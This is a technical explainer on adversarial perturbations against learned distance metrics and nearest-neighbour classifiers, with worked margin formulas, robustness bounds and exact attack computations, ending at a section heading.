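# Adversarial perturbations against learned distance metrics, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

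## Learned distances and adversarial perturbations

Metric learning trains a distance function from examples, so that inputs of the same class end up close together and inputs of different classes end up far apart. Software can then use the distance to find the stored patient record most like a new one, or the photograph in a database that shows the same face. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker picks to make a model go wrong. Most research on such perturbations concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that models built on learned distances have received little attention of this kind.

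### Scores and comparisons

Take a clinic that records two measurements per patient, fasting blood glucose and resting heart rate. Four patients already have a diagnosis (the numbers are invented):

| Patient | Glucose (mmol/L) | Heart rate (beats/min) | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 70 | healthy |
| B | 5.5 | 82 | healthy |
| C | 8.0 | 72 | diabetic |
| D | 9.0 | 80 | diabetic |

A fifth patient, who is in fact healthy, arrives with readings of 5.4 and 73.

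A standard classifier computes a score for each of a fixed set of classes without using stored examples. Training on the four records might produce two formulas, glucose − 7 for "diabetic" and 7 − glucose for "healthy". The new patient scores −1.6 for "diabetic" and 1.6 for "healthy", so the classifier outputs "healthy". The clinic could delete the table after training without affecting the classifier.

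A metric model keeps the table of patients and treats each one as a point. To label a new patient (the query), it measures the distance to every stored patient (the reference set) and copies the label of the closest. This rule is the nearest-neighbour classifier, or 1-NN; the K-NN version takes the majority label of the K closest. A prototype classifier replaces the stored patients with a few learned representative points per class.

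The rule fails here with ordinary Euclidean distance. The squared distance from the new patient to A is 0.4² + 3² = 9.16, and to C it is 2.6² + 1² = 7.76. B and D are much farther away. C is closest, so the rule outputs "diabetic". Heart rates span a wider range of numbers than glucose readings, so they dominate the distance even though glucose is the measurement that matters.

### The Mahalanobis distance and its deep version

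Metric learning fixes this by adjusting the distance. The best-studied form is the Mahalanobis distance,

d²_M(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′),

where training chooses the matrix M. M has to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that the result is never negative. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, take the square root in their definition but note that algorithms usually learn the squared form. Some papers use the squared form and drop the square from the symbol, which can confuse a reader who compares formulas.

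Any such M factors as M = LᵀL, and substituting this gives

d²_M(x, x′) = ‖Lx − Lx′‖².

A Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation L. For the clinic, an L that leaves glucose unchanged and divides heart rate by ten is enough, which gives an M with 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The squared distance to A drops to 0.25 and the squared distance to C is 6.77, so the new patient is classified as healthy. A general L can also combine the measurements. If L has fewer rows than columns, it maps the data to fewer dimensions, and two different patients can then have distance zero between them.

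Deep metric learning replaces L with a neural network f, so the distance becomes ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖. The vector f(x) is the embedding of x. *Fast Metric Learning For Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes the neural methods as often being nonlinear generalisations of the Mahalanobis ones. In the experiments in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and outputs an embedding of 128 numbers scaled to length one. The system then finds the nearest stored embedding and copies its label, as in the clinic example. A linear L stretches a given step in the input by the same factor wherever the step starts, whereas a network can stretch it a lot around one image and hardly at all around another.

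### Training from pairs and triplets

Most methods learn from statements about which examples belong together. The simplest statement concerns a pair. Writing d for the learned distance, the contrastive loss is

ℓ_pair = d(x, x′) if the two share a class, and max(0, α − d(x, x′)) if they do not.

Lowering it pulls same-class pairs together and pushes different-class pairs apart until they are at least α away from each other. A triplet consists of an input x, an example x⁺ of its own class and an example x⁻ of another class, and its loss looks only at relative distance:

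ℓ_triplet = max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α).

Panum and colleagues set α to 0.2 for their triplet models. If the same-class example lies at distance 0.5 and the other-class example at 0.6, the loss is 0.1 and training continues to widen the gap. At 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The distance margin is how much farther away the other-class example is in the learned distance. This differs from the adversarial margin, which is the smallest change to the original features that makes the two examples equally close.

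A standard classifier's loss on an example depends on that example and its label. A metric loss also depends on the other examples that the training procedure samples with it, and Panum and colleagues regard this as the main difference between the two settings. Ke adds that a metric model has no fixed target vector, since the centre of a class keeps moving until training ends.

Four linear methods recur in robustness experiments:

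- Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) makes the choice of neighbour random, with closer examples more likely, and maximises the expected number of training points that would pick a neighbour of their own class.
- Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) pulls each training point towards a few nearby examples of its class and penalises any example of another class whose squared distance does not exceed theirs by at least one.
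- Information-theoretic metric learning (ITML) keeps M as close as it can to a starting matrix, usually the one that gives plain Euclidean distance, while holding similar pairs below one threshold and dissimilar pairs above another.
- Local Fisher discriminant analysis (LFDA) rewrites, in terms of pairs of examples, the classical search for directions that separate the classes relative to the spread inside them.

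Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* that none of the four methods is designed to withstand small changes to the input. The methods' objectives are defined on the training points exactly as recorded.

### Where metric models are in use

The linear methods are mostly used for K-NN classification of tabular data. Deep embeddings are used for image search, face verification (checking whether two photographs show the same person) and person re-identification (finding the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras). One security application detects phishing by comparing a screenshot of a web page with screenshots of well-known brands.

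Much of the appeal of metric models is that they can handle classes that were absent from training. An operator can add a class by adding a labelled example to the reference set, whereas a standard classifier has one output per class and normally has to be changed. Tests often imitate this by using different classes for training and testing. Panum and colleagues, for example, used a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, training on the first half of the species and testing on the rest. The usual measure is Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest item in the reference set has the right class. Recall@1 on unperturbed test inputs corresponds to a classifier's clean accuracy.

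Ke divides the uses of learned distances into template matching, where labelled reference embeddings exist beforehand, and clustering, where the software groups unlabelled inputs by their distances to one another. Most of the robustness literature deals with template matching.

The training loss does not reliably show whether a model is a classifier or a metric model. According to *Towards classification-based representation learning for place recognition on LiDAR scans* (2025), early deep face recognition used classification losses, FaceNet then brought in the triplet loss, and later systems such as ArcFace returned to classification losses, modified to keep each class compact. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) treats the triplet loss as the main contrastive approach in its field, but also covers a system that combines it with a classification loss. All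 of these are metric models because they compare embeddings when in use.

### Small changes chosen on purpose

Suppose someone alters the new patient's glucose reading under the learned distance above. At 6.5 the nearest record is B and the output remains "healthy", but at 6.6 the nearest record is C and the output flips. The two-formula classifier still outputs "healthy" at 6.6, but this results from the numbers invented for the example and is not evidence about how the two families differ. A shift of 1.2 would be large for a real patient. In images, however, a change spread over thousands of pixels can flip the output without being visible to a person.

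Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single feature. A change of 0.3 in one feature and −0.4 in another has an L2 norm of 0.5 and an L∞ norm of 0.4. The perturbation radius is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. A single radius makes sense only if the features have comparable scales, and glucose and heart rate in raw units do not.

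The choice of norm matters more as inputs grow. Panum and colleagues tested an L∞ radius of 0.01 and an L2 radius of 4. Changing each of 150,528 values by 0.01 produces an L2 norm of about 3.9, so the two radii allow perturbations with nearly the same maximum L2 norm, but the L2 radius lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 4 would allow sixteen of them to go from fully dark to fully bright, which the L∞ limit forbids.

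Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit queries and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box testers make the strong assumption of full knowledge to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

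The same guide distinguishes evasion, which alters inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, which interferes with training. Evasion is the subject here. The distinction is a little less clear for K-NN because it keeps using its training records after training, but it still applies. Falsifying patient C's record before the clinic builds its model is poisoning, while falsifying the new patient's reading is evasion.

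Random noise is much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Consider the query's squared distance to an other-class example minus its squared distance to a same-class example. Under a Mahalanobis distance, this gap changes linearly as the query moves, so it shrinks fastest in one direction, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2022) derive in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning*. An attacker can move the query in exactly that direction. A random step of the same length in p dimensions typically changes the gap by only about 1/√p as much, and half the time it widens the gap. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, the factor is 1/28. Yang and colleagues note that LMNN's unit margin was meant to absorb small noise in the training data but can still be too small to withstand a deliberate perturbation. A model that passes a noise test may therefore have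 no useful protection against an attacker.

### Two error rates that bracket the truth

Each test input has a smallest change that makes the model wrong, which is zero if the model is already wrong. The true robust error at a given radius is the share of inputs for which this smallest change is within the radius. Computing this error exactly is often infeasible, so researchers bound the smallest change from above and below. A successful attack shows that the smallest change is no larger than the one it used, and a verification algorithm proves that no change below some size can succeed.

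Suppose five test inputs give these (invented) results, and the radius is 1.0:

| Input | Proved safe below | True smallest harmful change | Smallest change the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (already misclassified) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The attack finds perturbations within the radius that cause errors on inputs 1 and 2, so the empirical robust error is 40%. The proof covers only input 5, so the certified robust error is 80%. The true robust error is 60%, because input 3 is also vulnerable, though the attack missed it, and input 4 is robust, though the proof was too weak to show it.

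In practice, the empirical and certified robust errors can be far apart. Wang and colleagues tested 11-NN with Euclidean distance on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an L2 radius of 1.0. A black-box attack that uses only the predicted label gave an empirical robust error of 10.4%, while the certified robust error was 36.0%. For 1-NN, they could compute the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly, so the two errors were both 27.4%. Because a weak attack can lower the empirical error and a loose proof can raise the certified error, neither is a reliable measure of robustness on its own.

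### What "adversarial metric learning" usually means

A search for this subject turns up papers that use adversarially generated examples to train a distance metric rather than to attack one. *Adversarial Metric Learning* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2018) uses one training stage to generate pairs that the current distance misjudges, with similar points far apart and dissimilar points close together, and another to learn a distance that gets both these and the original pairs right. The aim is better discrimination on ambiguous test pairs, and the experiments measure classification and verification performance. The method penalizes generated points for their learned distance from the originals, whereas an attacker's budget is a hard limit on changes to the original features. *Deep Adversarial Metric Learning* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to images, using a generator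 to turn easy examples from other classes into hard ones for training the embedding network.

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) use metric learning to defend a standard classifier against attacks. They add a triplet loss on its internal representation, with a perturbed image as the x of each triplet, and report up to 4% higher accuracy under attack than earlier robust training methods. The finished model still outputs class probabilities and does not compare inputs with a reference set, so this is a different topic from attacks on learned distances.

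## How a learned distance magnifies small input changes

Under a Mahalanobis distance, an exact formula gives the smallest harmful change to an input for any triplet. The formula explains how tiny changes to the original features can flip a model's output even when its classes are far apart in the learned distance. Neural networks have no such formula, but a weaker guarantee of the same kind holds for them under one condition.

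### The smallest change that flips a triplet

For a triplet (x, x⁺, x⁻) in which x is the query, define the gap

g(x) = d²_M(x, x⁻) − d²_M(x, x⁺).

This is the distance margin in squared form. While it is positive, x is closer to x⁺, and an attacker has to bring it down to zero. Multiplying out the two distances gives

d²_M(x, x⁻) = xᵀMx − 2xᵀMx⁻ + x⁻ᵀMx⁻

d²_M(x, x⁺) = xᵀMx − 2xᵀMx⁺ + x⁺ᵀMx⁺.

The quadratic term xᵀMx appears in both and cancels, which leaves

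g(x) = 2xᵀM(x⁺ − x⁻) + x⁻ᵀMx⁻ − x⁺ᵀMx⁺.

So g is affine: a weighted sum of the query's features plus a constant. Its gradient, 2M(x⁺ − x⁻), is the same wherever the query lies. Adding a perturbation δ to the query changes the gap by 2δᵀM(x⁺ − x⁻). Among all perturbations of length r, the one that points along M(x⁻ − x⁺) lowers the gap the most, by 2r‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖. The attacker succeeds once this equals g(x), so

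adversarial margin = g(x) / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖).

If x is already closer to x⁻, the margin is zero. Yang and colleagues derive the formula with Lagrange multipliers, and Wang and colleagues derive it from the dual of the same optimisation problem.

The adversarial margin has the same form as the distance from a point to a linear classifier's boundary. If a classifier decides by the sign of wᵀx + b, that distance is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖, and setting w = 2M(x⁺ − x⁻) gives the adversarial margin. Each pair of stored examples from different classes therefore acts as a linear classifier. Training a standard linear classifier fits w directly, whereas training a metric model fits only M, and w then follows from M and the two stored examples.

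An exact formula for a model's robustness does not make the model robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, notes that for linear classifiers, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is easy to compute but may be tiny.

The formula above measures the perturbation in the L2 norm. For other norms, only the denominator changes. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the general rule for Euclidean prototype classifiers. The same argument works with M, and the denominator becomes the dual norm of M(x⁺ − x⁻). For an L∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of that vector's entries. If all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit carry equal weight, this sum is 28 times the L2 norm, so the L∞ margin is 28 times smaller than the L2 margin.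 Voráček and Hein also note that pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. The nearest point on the boundary may fall outside this range, and then the smallest valid perturbation is larger than the formula gives.

### A worked example

Let x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (1, 0) and x⁻ = (2, 0.2). With M equal to the identity, the squared distance from x is 1 to x⁺ and 2² + 0.2² = 4.04 to x⁻, so the distance margin is 3.04. The difference x⁺ − x⁻ is (−1, −0.2), with length 1.02, so the adversarial margin is 3.04 / (2 × 1.02) = 1.49.

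Now let M = diag(1, 100), which multiplies squared differences in the second feature by 100. The squared distance to x⁺ is still 1, because x and x⁺ agree in that feature. The squared distance to x⁻ rises to 4 + 100 × 0.04 = 8, so the distance margin grows to 7. But M(x⁺ − x⁻) is (−1, −20), with length 20.02, so the adversarial margin falls to 7 / 40.05 = 0.17.

| M | Distance margin (squared) | Adversarial margin |
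|---|---|---|
| identity | 3.04 | 1.49 |
| diag(1, 10) | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| diag(1, 100) | 7 | 0.17 |
| diag(1, 1000) | 43 | 0.11 |
| 10 × identity | 30.4 | 1.49 |

The metric diag(1, 100) is more than twice as good as the Euclidean distance on this triplet by the usual standard of metric learning, but an attacker can defeat it with less than an eighth of the input change needed to defeat the Euclidean distance.

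With the identity, the points equally far from both examples lie on the line x₁ + 0.2x₂ = 1.52. With diag(1, 100), they lie on x₁ + 20x₂ = 3.5. An attacker who could change only the first feature would have to move it by 1.52 under the identity and by 3.5 under the learned distance, so the learned distance is more robust in that direction. For the second feature, however, the required change drops from 7.6 to 0.175. Because the attacker can choose the direction, robustness depends on the direction that requires the smallest change.

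Both lines pass through the point (1.5, 0.1), the midpoint of x⁺ and x⁻. The boundary passes through this point for every M, because the midpoint differs from the two examples by the same vector with opposite signs. Training a Mahalanobis distance can therefore only tilt the boundary around the midpoint, and no M can raise the adversarial margin above the distance from x to the midpoint, which is 1.503 here. The Euclidean distance already achieves 1.49, so a learned metric can barely increase the margin on this triplet but can reduce it a lot. For a query far from the line through x⁺ and x⁻, the Euclidean margin can be much smaller than the distance to the midpoint, and a good M can increase it.

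### Why training does not look after the adversarial margin

The distance margin g(x) is the numerator of the formula. LMNN penalises a triplet until g(x) reaches 1, at which point the adversarial margin is 1 / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖). LMNN's objective does not include this denominator, so the adversarial margin can be large or small depending on M. One remedy is to keep M small by limiting its spectral norm (the most it can stretch any vector), but Yang and colleagues point out that it is hard to satisfy the distance margin for all triplets with a small M. They instead use the formula to add a penalty on small adversarial margins.

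LMNN penalises distance between same-class neighbours, which limits how much M stretches directions along which they differ. The penalty has little effect on directions along which they hardly differ. In the worked example, x and x⁺ have the same value in the second feature and x⁻ is 0.2 away. A heavy weight on this feature adds nothing to the same-class distance and a lot to the other-class distance. A metric learner is supposed to find features like this, which vary little within a class and differ reliably between classes. But if the classes differ by only 0.2 in the feature, an attacker can cover the difference with a change of that order. As the weight grows without limit, the adversarial margin approaches 0.1, half the difference.

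Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They study the hypothesis margin, which is how far every stored prototype could move, each in any direction, without changing the label of an input x. For a distance that comes from a norm or seminorm (a norm that may be zero for some nonzero vectors), this margin equals half the difference between the unsquared distances from x to the nearest other-class prototype and to the nearest same-class one. They prove that any perturbation that changes the label must be at least as large as this margin, if the perturbation is measured with the classifier's own distance. Training with a triplet loss therefore improves robustness, but only as measured in the learned distance.

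The worked example shows how much the proviso matters. Measured with the learned distance, the smallest successful change has length 1.49 under the identity and 1.57 under diag(1, 100), so the second metric looks slightly more robust. But measured in the original features, the second metric is more than eight times as fragile. Saralajew and colleagues warn that methods with a learned distance, including LMNN, might therefore seem not to be robust in standard tests. They cite an earlier experiment where this happened to GMLVQ, a prototype method that learns M along with its prototypes.

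The more relevant of the two measurements depends on the attacker. Someone who alters pixels or sensor readings works in the original features, so a budget in the learned distance would reflect that attacker's limits only if changes that are large in the learned distance were also hard to make.

### Overall scale, and systems with a threshold

In the last row of the table, M is the identity multiplied by 10. The distance margin grows tenfold, but the adversarial margin stays at 1.49. Scaling any M by a constant leaves the adversarial margin unchanged, because the constant multiplies both g(x) and ‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖ and cancels. It also preserves the order of the neighbours, so a 1-NN or K-NN classifier gives the same output for every query, perturbed or not. A large distance margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness, nor is a large M evidence of fragility. The fragility of nearest-neighbour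 decisions comes from stretching some directions much more than others.

The scale of M no longer cancels in a face verification system, which compares the query with one stored reference and accepts if the distance is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the system accepts when d²_M(x, reference) ≤ 1. With M equal to the identity, it accepts photos within Euclidean distance 1 of the reference. With M = 4 × identity, it accepts only those within 0.5. A genuine photo at distance 0.5 could tolerate a change of 0.5 before, but now sits exactly on the boundary. An impostor's photo at distance 3 had to move by 2 before and now has to move by 2.5. Scaling up the metric therefore makes false rejections easier to cause and false acceptances harder. If the operator also multiplies the threshold by 4, the acceptance radius returns to 1, so robustness figures for a verification system mean little without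 the threshold.

### From one triplet to the whole reference set

A nearest-neighbour classifier compares the query with every stored example, so the margin of a single triplet can be smaller or larger than the change needed to alter the output. It is smaller in the clinic example from the first section. Under the clinic's learned distance, the closest healthy record to the new patient (glucose 5.4) is A and the closest diabetic record is C. The adversarial margin of that triplet is 1.09, almost all of it in glucose. A patient moved that far is as close to C as to A, but B, another healthy record, is closer than either, so the output stays "healthy".

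Wang and colleagues turn the triplet margins into a guarantee for the whole classifier. To make the output wrong, the query has to end up closer to some other-class example than to every same-class example. For each other-class example, the largest of its triplet margins is therefore a lower bound on the change required, and the smallest of these bounds is a lower bound for 1-NN as a whole:

| Diabetic record | Triplet margin with A | Triplet margin with B | Larger of the two |
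|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| D | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The bound is 1.19, consistent with the first section, where the output flipped between glucose readings of 6.5 and 6.6. It is exact here because the smallest change that makes C as close as B also leaves A farther away. With many stored examples, a change that meets the hardest single condition may fail another, and then the smallest change that flips the output is larger than the bound. For K-NN, Wang and colleagues replace the largest and smallest margins with the k-th largest and k-th smallest, where k = (K + 1)/2. Computing their bound takes time proportional to the square of the number of stored examples, whatever K is.

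Taking the minimum over other-class examples avoids overstating the margin. The other-class example closest to the query may not be the easiest to reach, because the denominator differs from pair to pair, so checking only the nearest example of each class can miss the attacker's best target.

### Simulated and measured margins

Yang and colleagues built two small datasets to see how LMNN affects the adversarial margin. The first has two features. One class fills a rectangle. Most of the other class lies in a strip half a unit below it, and the other 20 points lie against the rectangle's right-hand edge. LMNN gives more weight to the horizontal feature, where the classes touch. Its matrix has 10.2 and 7.8 on the diagonal, compared with 1 and 1 for the Euclidean distance. The mean adversarial margin drops only from 0.17 with the Euclidean distance to 0.15 with LMNN. It is 0.16 with their own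 method, which gives more weight to the vertical feature. All three distances classify 99.09% of test points correctly. LMNN enlarges distances a great deal in this dataset, but it does so in both directions, so most of the enlargement cancels.

The second dataset has three features, and the third is the sum of the first two plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.01). Statisticians call such features collinear. The two classes have 100 points each and overlap slightly.

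| Distance | Mean adversarial margin | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.83 | not reported |
| LMNN | 0.05 | 95.5% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 0.70 | 96.0% |

LMNN's accuracy does not reveal a problem, but its mean margin is about a seventeenth of the Euclidean one. The published matrices show why. Since the third feature is nearly the sum of the other two, all the data lie very close to a plane. Under LMNN's matrix, a unit step off this plane adds about 60 to the squared distance, while a unit step along the line between the class means adds only 1 or 2. Under the matrix from Yang and colleagues' method, each of these steps adds a little under 1.

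For two examples that differ along the line between the class means, x⁺ − x⁻ is proportional to (1, 1, 2). Multiplying this difference by LMNN's matrix, as in the formula, gives the best attack direction, which is proportional to (11, 13, −8). The attack moves the first two features one way and the third the other way. Clean data almost never vary like this, because the third feature follows the sum of the first two, so test accuracy cannot reveal the metric's sensitivity in this direction.

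Yang and colleagues explain the result somewhat differently, arguing that equal weights on all three features leave little room for perturbation, whereas a metric that relies on the third feature alone would ignore changes to the other two. Their method does give the third feature the largest weight. But the Euclidean distance weights all features equally and has the largest of the three margins, so their argument cannot be the whole explanation. The stretching off the plane accounts for all three margins.

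The simulation was designed to have this flaw, so it does not show how common the flaw is. The same paper also reports mean adversarial margins on real data, including Isolet, a set of spoken letters with 617 features. On Isolet, the choice of metric learner affected robustness far more than accuracy. LMNN had a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a margin of 0.110. SCML, which builds M from a weighted set of simple components, had 90.7% and 0.068. A version of LMNN with a penalty that favours simpler (low-rank) matrices had 91.1% and 0.151. The accuracies vary by about four points between training sets, so the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the methods, but the largest margin is more than twice the smallest.

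The Isolet results also support the first section's point about random noise. The noise added to the test inputs had an average length of 0.42, nearly four times LMNN's mean adversarial margin, but accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. With 617 features, the 1/√p factor is about 1/25, so noise of this size corresponds to an attack of only about 0.02.

### What carries over to deep embeddings

With a neural network f in place of a linear transformation, the squared gap is still affine in the embedding f(x), but no longer in the input x. Near a given input, the network behaves roughly like a linear map with matrix J (the Jacobian, which holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every input). The adversarial margin is then approximately

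g(x) / (2‖Jᵀ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))‖).

J is constant for a linear transformation, and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. In a network, J varies with the input, so the approximation can fail before the attacker reaches the boundary. A guarantee requires a limit on how much the network can stretch input changes anywhere in a neighbourhood of x.

The Lipschitz constant provides that limit. A network is L-Lipschitz near x if, for every small enough δ,

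‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

(L is now a number and no longer the matrix of the linear case.) Let D⁺ be the unsquared embedding distance from the query to the nearest same-class example and D⁻ the distance to the nearest other-class example. A perturbation δ moves the query's embedding by at most L‖δ‖. By the triangle inequality, D⁺ can grow by at most that much and D⁻ can shrink by at most that much. The difference D⁻ − D⁺ therefore shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖, and the nearest example keeps its class as long as

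‖δ‖ < (D⁻ − D⁺) / (2L).

The distances have to be unsquared because squared distances do not obey the triangle inequality. Voráček and Hein prove that the half-difference bound requires only this inequality, so the bound applies to any stored examples or prototypes, however the system obtained the distance.

The triplet from the first section has embedding distances of 0.5 and 0.8, a difference of 0.3. If L is 1, the guaranteed radius is 0.15, meaning that no shorter perturbation can change the nearest example's class. If L is 100, the radius is 0.0015. The training loss is zero in both cases. When embeddings have length one, as in Panum and colleagues' models, two of them are at most 2 apart, so the guaranteed radius cannot exceed 1/L however well the training goes.

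Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the underlying principle in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Suppose that a network f is L-Lipschitz around x, and that the classifier on top of it gives the same label to every embedding within distance ε of f(x). Then the combined model gives the same label to every input within distance ε/L of x, because the embedding of any such input is within L × ε/L = ε of f(x). Khan et al. call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is useful because it separates the role of the stored examples, which determine ε, from that of the network, which determines L.

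Half the difference in distances is a safe value for ε, but not the best one. For a single triplet, the exact distance from f(x) to the boundary in the embedding space is

(D⁻² − D⁺²) / (2‖f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)‖).

The two stored embeddings are at most D⁺ + D⁻ apart, so this is at least (D⁻ − D⁺)/2, with equality only when f(x) lies on the straight line between them. If the stored embeddings in the example are 0.6 apart, ε rises from 0.15 to 0.325. Dividing by L still assumes that the network stretches the attacker's direction as much as it stretches any direction, which may be far too cautious.

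The theorem is not specific to metric learning, and standard classifiers have a matching result that depends on L in the same way. According to Brau and colleagues, a classifier's predicted class cannot change while the L2 perturbation is below the difference between its two highest scores divided by √2 L. The factor is √2 instead of 2 because the two scores are coordinates of one output vector, and a shift of length s in that vector changes the difference between two coordinates by at most √2 s. Scores and embedding distances have different units, so the smaller factor does not make classifiers more robust.

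### Why an unconstrained network leaves the guarantee empty

If training places no limit on the Lipschitz constant L, a radius in embedding space carries no information about the input. Khan and colleagues note that an unconstrained network can turn an arbitrarily small input change into an embedding change larger than ε. Brau and colleagues explain that any particular network built from standard feed-forward layers has a finite Lipschitz constant. After ordinary training, however, its value is unknown, and computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network.

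Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a simple upper bound on L, but it is usually much too high. Ten layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 3 give a bound of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. For the triplet with distances 0.5 and 0.8, the guaranteed radius is then 0.0000025. The smallest step in an 8-bit colour value is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee does not cover any change that an 8-bit image can contain. The high bound does not prove that the network is fragile, because the directions in which the layers stretch most may not line up, and the true L may be much lower.

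Reducing L helps only if it increases the ratio of ε to L. Halving every embedding halves L, but it also halves all the distances, so the guaranteed radius stays the same, just as rescaling M changed nothing in the linear case. At the extreme, a network that maps every input to the same point has L = 0 but cannot tell any two inputs apart. Training therefore has to keep the classes apart while limiting L.

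Khan and colleagues try to do this with a penalty. For each training image, they add random noise to produce a neighbour and penalise the network if the two embeddings are more than L times as far apart as the two images, with L set to 0.032. The penalty does not enforce this limit. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs still broke it on MNIST, and 95% did on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The ratio of embedding distance to image distance averaged 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their models' robustness as empirical and do not present ε/0.032 as a certified radius.

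Even a low violation rate would not rule out large stretches, because the sampled neighbours lie in random directions. The MNIST network maps 784 pixels to an embedding of 16 numbers. For a linear map with these dimensions, the largest stretch is at least √(784/16) = 7 times the root-mean-square stretch over random directions, since at most 16 independent directions can affect the output. If the network is close to linear over the region, an average stretch of 0.028 implies a worst-case stretch of about 0.2 or more, six times the target.

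## How an attack on a distance-based model is computed

The usual attack on a standard classifier follows the gradient of the training loss. The attacker holds the model fixed, treats the input as the variable and changes it so that the loss on the true label rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y)),

where ℓ is the loss, y the true label and r the perturbation radius in the L∞ norm. Taking the sign spends the full budget on every feature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step leaves the permitted radius, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it. With an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

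### Two obstacles

This recipe needs a loss that responds to small changes in the input, which a nearest-neighbour vote does not provide. In the clinic example, the output stays "healthy" as the new patient's glucose rises from 5.4 to 6.5, then jumps to "diabetic" before 6.6. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at it, so the attacker cannot use a gradient to choose a direction. A standard classifier's label is also a step function, but it is computed from smooth scores, and the loss uses those. A metric model computes its vote from smooth distances, and the attacker has to decide which of them to change.

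That choice matters because a metric loss also depends on the examples the input is compared with. For the first section's triplet, with embedding distances of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss stays zero under small changes to the input, so PGD on this loss would not move the input. Replacing the other-class example with one at distance 0.6 would give a usable gradient for the same model and query.

### The exact attack on 1-NN

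For a Mahalanobis 1-NN classifier, the attacker can do without the loss gradient altogether. Wang and colleagues compute the smallest successful perturbation by considering each other-class example x_j in turn and solving

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to d²_M(x + δ, x_j) ≤ d²_M(x + δ, x_i) for every same-class example x_i.

The perturbed query has to be at least as close to x_j as to all the same-class examples at once. As in the triplet formula, the quadratic terms cancel, and each condition becomes linear in δ:

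(x_i − x_j)ᵀMδ ≤ ½(d²_M(x, x_i) − d²_M(x, x_j)).

Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The shortest δ across all the programs is the smallest adversarial perturbation. Each program needs no conditions on the remaining other-class examples, because the output is wrong whichever other-class example ends up closest.

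The clinic example has two programs, one for each diabetic record. The program for C has two conditions, one for A and one for B, and its solution raises glucose by 1.19 and lowers heart rate by 0.05. The attacker can skip the program for D because its solution must be at least as long as the largest triplet margin involving D, which is 1.80, and the solution for C has length 1.19.

Skipping programs in this way makes the method practical. The algorithm sorts the other-class examples by distance, solves the program for the closest one, and then solves another only if its lower bound is below the length of the shortest perturbation found so far. The Euclidean version comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019). On MNIST, each test digit has about 54,000 other-class examples, each with its own program. The algorithm had to solve 2.53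 of these programs on average, compared with 25 without the sorting.

Each remaining program has thousands of conditions, but only those that hold with equality at the solution affect it. In a sample of 100 programs, there were about 50 of these out of 7,600. A solver that adjusts one condition's weight at a time exploits this and ran more than 60 times faster than three general-purpose solvers. For perturbations measured in the L1 or L∞ norm, the conditions are the same, but each quadratic program becomes a linear one.

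### Why the exact attack does not scale with K

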